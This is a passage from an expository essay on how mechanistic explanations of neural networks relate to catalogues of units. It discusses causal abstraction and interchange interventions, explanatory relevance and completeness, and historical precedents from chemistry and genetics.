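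Siegel and Craver agree that the law helps to explain the pop. They deny that it explains why gases expand when heated, because that is the regularity it describes. An explanation of the regularity has to include the fact that molecules in a hotter gas hit the balloon's wall harder. The same distinction applies to steering a language model. Amplifying a "baseball" feature may explain why a particular poem mentions baseball, but not how the model writes about baseball.

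An intervention can also have an effect without showing that the part it targets is relevant. Siegel and Craver note that removing a brain region might abolish a memory only because neighbouring tissue swells after the damage. Stimulating a region might bring back a memory only because activity spreads to its neighbours.

### Whether more detail makes an explanation better

Craver denies that a longer description of a mechanism must explain better, though critics have accused him and other mechanists of believing this. The belief would be awkward because scientists leave nearly everything out of their explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists omit details for good practical reasons.

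Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan also argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on which contrast is being explained. If someone asks why a damaged cash register showed 2 instead of 12, the missing carry lever is relevant, but the metal it was made of is not. If they ask why the lever snapped instead of bending, the metal is relevant and the rules of addition are not.

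This reply is sensible, but it leaves two problems, which Beate Krickel and Matej Kohár raised in a talk and summarized in the Brains Blog's *Beate Krickel and Matej Kohár on the Completeness of Mechanistic Explanation* (2019). They think it is still unclear how to decide what is relevant to a given contrast. They also describe a "vertical" version of the objection, in which every relevant part has parts of its own, so adding those might seem to improve the explanation too. Siegel and Craver treat where to stop as an open question.

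Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, gives a reason to leave some detail out of a brain model. A model that includes everything may be as complex as what it is meant to explain, and so just as hard to understand. Philosophers call this Bonini's paradox.

Researchers can sometimes measure which details matter. In the fly vision model, merging the four subtypes of T4 cell did not harm the predictions, but merging all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another ruined them. The distinction between T4 subtypes was therefore irrelevant to the model's predictions on that task, though it may matter for another.

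A general-purpose catalogue can't mark which of its entries are relevant, because relevance depends on the question, and the catalogue is made before anyone asks one. Williams and colleagues go further and reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a particular purpose. Some divisions are still worse than others. One that leaves out the carry lever, for example, is bad for answering a question about the register's total.

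### Finding an algorithm inside a network

If the right level of detail depends on the question, researchers need a way to test whether a simplified description is true of a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a test in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the network and the algorithm it supposedly carries out as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others.

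A researcher then needs two translations. The first, τ, turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and "run" gives the result of running either one with the intervention in place. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change first and then running the algorithm.

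Suppose a network outputs a + b + c, and a researcher thinks it stores a + b in one place and then adds c. On the inputs (1, 2, 3), that place should hold 3, and the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), that place should hold 9. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again but replaces the activity in that place with its activity from the (4, 5, 6) run. If the researcher is right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12.

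This experiment, an interchange intervention, can reveal when a place merely correlates with a + b. If the place holds a copy of a + b that the rest of the network doesn't use, the output stays at 6. If it holds only a, which tends to be large when a + b is large, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it holds the sum that the network does use, the output is 15.

One correct result doesn't show that the place holds a + b, though. A place that holds b + c would also produce 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, and so would a place that holds a + c. The test can't distinguish these cases because all three inputs increased by the same amount. If the activity comes from (4, 5, 7) instead, a place that holds a + b still gives 12, but the other two give 13.

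The swap also makes the network act on a false sum, since the inputs 1 and 2 don't add up to 9. Geiger and colleagues say that part of a system represents something only if the part carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the information can be wrong, as it is after the swap.

### Why several abstractions can pass

Even unlimited testing may leave more than one abstraction that fits a network. One harmless reason is that accurate descriptions can differ in detail. For example, a network that adds two numbers and then adds a third to the result can also be described as adding three numbers.

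A more serious reason is that researchers have some freedom in choosing the translation, and often need it. Geiger and colleagues describe networks that compare two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that held the results for the separate pairs. They found those results after rotating the axes along which they measured the neurons' joint activity, so that a mixture of many neurons' activity represented each result.

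Too much freedom in describing units, however, can make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't use. Suppose that a + b = 3 and c = 3. One unit holds a + b but nothing reads it, while another calculates a + b + c directly from the inputs and supplies the output, 6. Changing the first unit alone leaves the output at 6, which shows that the network doesn't use it. But a researcher could describe the two units as holding a + b and c, since subtracting the first from the second gives c. To set "a + b" to 9 and keep "c" at 3, the researcher must write 9 into the first unit and 12 into the second. The output is then 12, as it would be if the network added a and b first and then added c, but only because the researcher did the addition. This can happen even when the translation between units and variables uses only subtraction.

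Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the problem is general. If a network solves a task, is large enough and loses almost no information between layers, then any algorithm for that task counts as an abstraction of the network under some translation. Such translations can be extremely contrived. Geiger and colleagues see a benefit in this result, since each translation could in principle be used to control the network through concepts people understand. But Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the translations in practice.

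Geiger and colleagues therefore use prediction to decide which abstractions are worth having. If a network has a general algorithm for comparing pairs, someone who knows the algorithm should be able to predict its answers for new kinds of pairs. In one study they cite, researchers located the variables a language model used for a task and could then better predict its answers on variants of the task. One variant might ask whether a price lies between two others in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A contrived translation that fits only the examples used to find it would probably fail such a test.

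Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, but not a complete list of its units. Neither the definition of causal abstraction nor the test for it supplies that hypothesis.

### When there may be no short account

For many abilities, the hypothesis may be impossible to write down. Lillicrap and Kording, who think that understanding requires a compact description, use balloons as an example of knowledge that can't be described compactly. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song features red ones. No short rule implies all of these facts, so none could replace a network that has learned them.

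Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain as physicists describe a gas, using temperature and pressure to summarise the motion of many atoms. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison is misleading because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry effects of experience going back to birth.

They would instead explain a network by what produced it: its architecture, its training objective and its learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although training leaves it with millions of weights. A basic learning rule fits on one line:

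new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how fast the network's error rises as the weight increases, and η sets the step size. If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and η is 0.1, the new weight is 0.3. The same rule applies to every weight. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists similarly study how the brain develops and learns.

Their figures for the brain don't settle whether people learn more information than their DNA contains. They put an upper limit of six billion bits, about 750 megabytes, on the information in human DNA, and note that much of it is redundant or has nothing to do with the brain. They also cite an estimate that people know more than a megabyte about their own language, which is far below that limit. Learned knowledge clearly exceeds the limit only on their looser guess that people might know megabytes about each of some 30,000 kinds of object.

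The proposal explains some things well. The training objective, for example, explains why the one-neuron model described earlier should give its neuron two meanings instead of one. But the same recipe can produce different mechanisms. The 50 fly vision models shared their wiring, task and training method, yet their T4c cells did not all prefer the same direction of motion. Nobody could tell from the recipe alone which direction a given model's cells would prefer. The recipe would be even less help in explaining why a language model gave a particular answer.

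A system that is impossible to summarise as a whole can still have parts that are easy to summarise. A language model might need a great many separate facts about balloons but only one procedure for addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evidence that networks sometimes learn such procedures. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. By several measures its internal complexity usually falls, and it appears to have replaced a long list of cases with something shorter.

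An artificial network can also be simpler than its number of neurons suggests. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe its state at any moment. This network is much simpler than a brain, and researchers designed it to have low-dimensional activity. But it shows that the number of units is a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be.

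Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may one day find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly. Their argument is best read as a warning that a short account of everything a model does is unlikely. It does not rule out short accounts of particular abilities.

### Chemistry, genetics and the case for listing first

Supporters of cataloguing can reply that every science looks hopeless before it has identified its basic units. Neuroscience has long had a version of this view. *Neurobiological reduction* describes a "radical neuron doctrine", which holds that the properties of neurons explain psychology, and a "trivial" one, which holds that neurons carry out mental processes but psychological explanations remain independent.

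In AI research, Cammarata expects that legible neurons will allow "rapid normal science". Normal science is the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for steady problem-solving within a shared framework. Cammarata imagines researchers examining neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them and using AI agents to test explanations on a large scale. Cammarata does not propose finishing an inventory first, and contrasts this approach with starting from a list of hypothesised features and trying to extract them all.

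Interpretability researchers may lack the shared framework that normal science needs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on basic concepts. Readable neurons would give researchers common objects to study, but researchers could still disagree about what counts as an explanation.

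Chemistry is the most encouraging precedent. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier published a list of 33 simple substances, which included light, heat and several compounds that nobody could yet break down. The list was still useful, partly because chemists could test whether a substance belonged on it by trying to decompose it.

By 1869 chemists knew about 63 elements and had measured their atomic weights. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged them roughly in order of weight and noticed that similar properties recurred at intervals. The pattern left gaps, and he predicted what would fill them. For the gap below silicon, he predicted an element with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Chemists discovered germanium in 1886. Its atomic weight is 72.6 and its density is 5.3 grams per cubic centimetre.

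Chemists could use the list of known elements to predict new ones because its entries included numbers they could compare, and those numbers revealed a regularity. The resulting periodic table didn't explain that regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the table as a taxonomy that contains information about many mechanisms but is not itself a mechanism. Decades later, physicists explained the recurring properties by how electrons are arranged in atoms.

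Genetics developed in nearly the opposite order. Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of almost exactly three to one. This ratio is expected if each parent carries one factor for round and one for wrinkled and passes on either with equal probability, and if a single round factor is enough to make a seed round. A quarter of the seeds then receive two wrinkled factors, and the rest are round. Mendel inferred hereditary units from the pattern they explained, without a catalogue of them. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of several genes on a fly's chromosome from how often flies inherited them together, long before anyone knew what genes were made of.

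Krakauer and colleagues quote Richard Dawkins's point that the main principles of genetics came from external evidence, before biologists had seriously considered the molecular structure of the gene. The history of science therefore doesn't show that an inventory of units must come first. In both sciences, progress depended on finding a regularity that connected the units, which researchers could do before or after listing them.

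Some catalogues of networks contain hints of such regularities. In the mouse visual cortex, a cell's position on a single scale of gene activity helped predict how arousal would affect it. Cammarata reports that neurons in language models add related meanings to an earlier one. This finding would resemble Mendeleev's achievement more closely if researchers could examine a neuron early in training and predict which meanings it would add. So far it mainly makes sense of responses that researchers have already seen.

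Chemists also had to describe iron only once, because the entry applies to every iron atom. Researchers may not have that advantage with language models, where an entry for a neuron applies to one unit in one model. When researchers compared a small model with GPT-2, only about 7% of its neurons had a close match. Unless they find units or patterns that recur across models, researchers will have to start a new catalogue for each one.

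### From finding a unit to finding its place

Hu and colleagues offer a way to connect a catalogue to an explanation before either is complete. They separate the inferences that lead from noticing a unit to describing a mechanism, and ask for different evidence for each. The network that adds a, b and c can illustrate these inferences.

Suppose researchers find a neuron whose activity follows a + b. They should ask how far the finding depends on their method, because another way of measuring or replacing the activity might give a different result. They should also treat it as a hypothesis that a single neuron is the right unit to study. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron individually selective for information about a task. The researchers could still read that information from the remaining population, so a list of the selective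 neurons would have left it out.

The swaps described above can help answer the next questions, about use and role. Inserting the neuron's activity from (4, 5, 6) tests whether the network uses the neuron to add, and inserting its activity from (4, 5, 7) tests whether the neuron holds a + b or b + c.

Even a correct description of the neuron's role doesn't establish how it works with others. A second neuron might also hold a + b and take over when the first fails, or each might supply half of the sum. Researchers can distinguish these arrangements by changing the neurons separately and together and measuring the intermediate steps, much as they did with the two halves of the mouse's motor cortex.

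Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what stays the same in other conditions and other networks. A second network trained on the same task might also add a and b first, but with different neurons. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training stages and model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, individual neurons are the wrong level for a general explanation, and researchers should reconsider the units they chose at the start.

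Hu and colleagues developed these principles from past research and have not shown that teams who follow them reach better explanations. The principles also don't specify how much evidence each step needs or when to stop. But they make it easier to see what a catalogue entry has established. An entry that records only which texts activate a neuron is at the start of the process, and a well-chosen swap can take it further without labelling the rest of the network.
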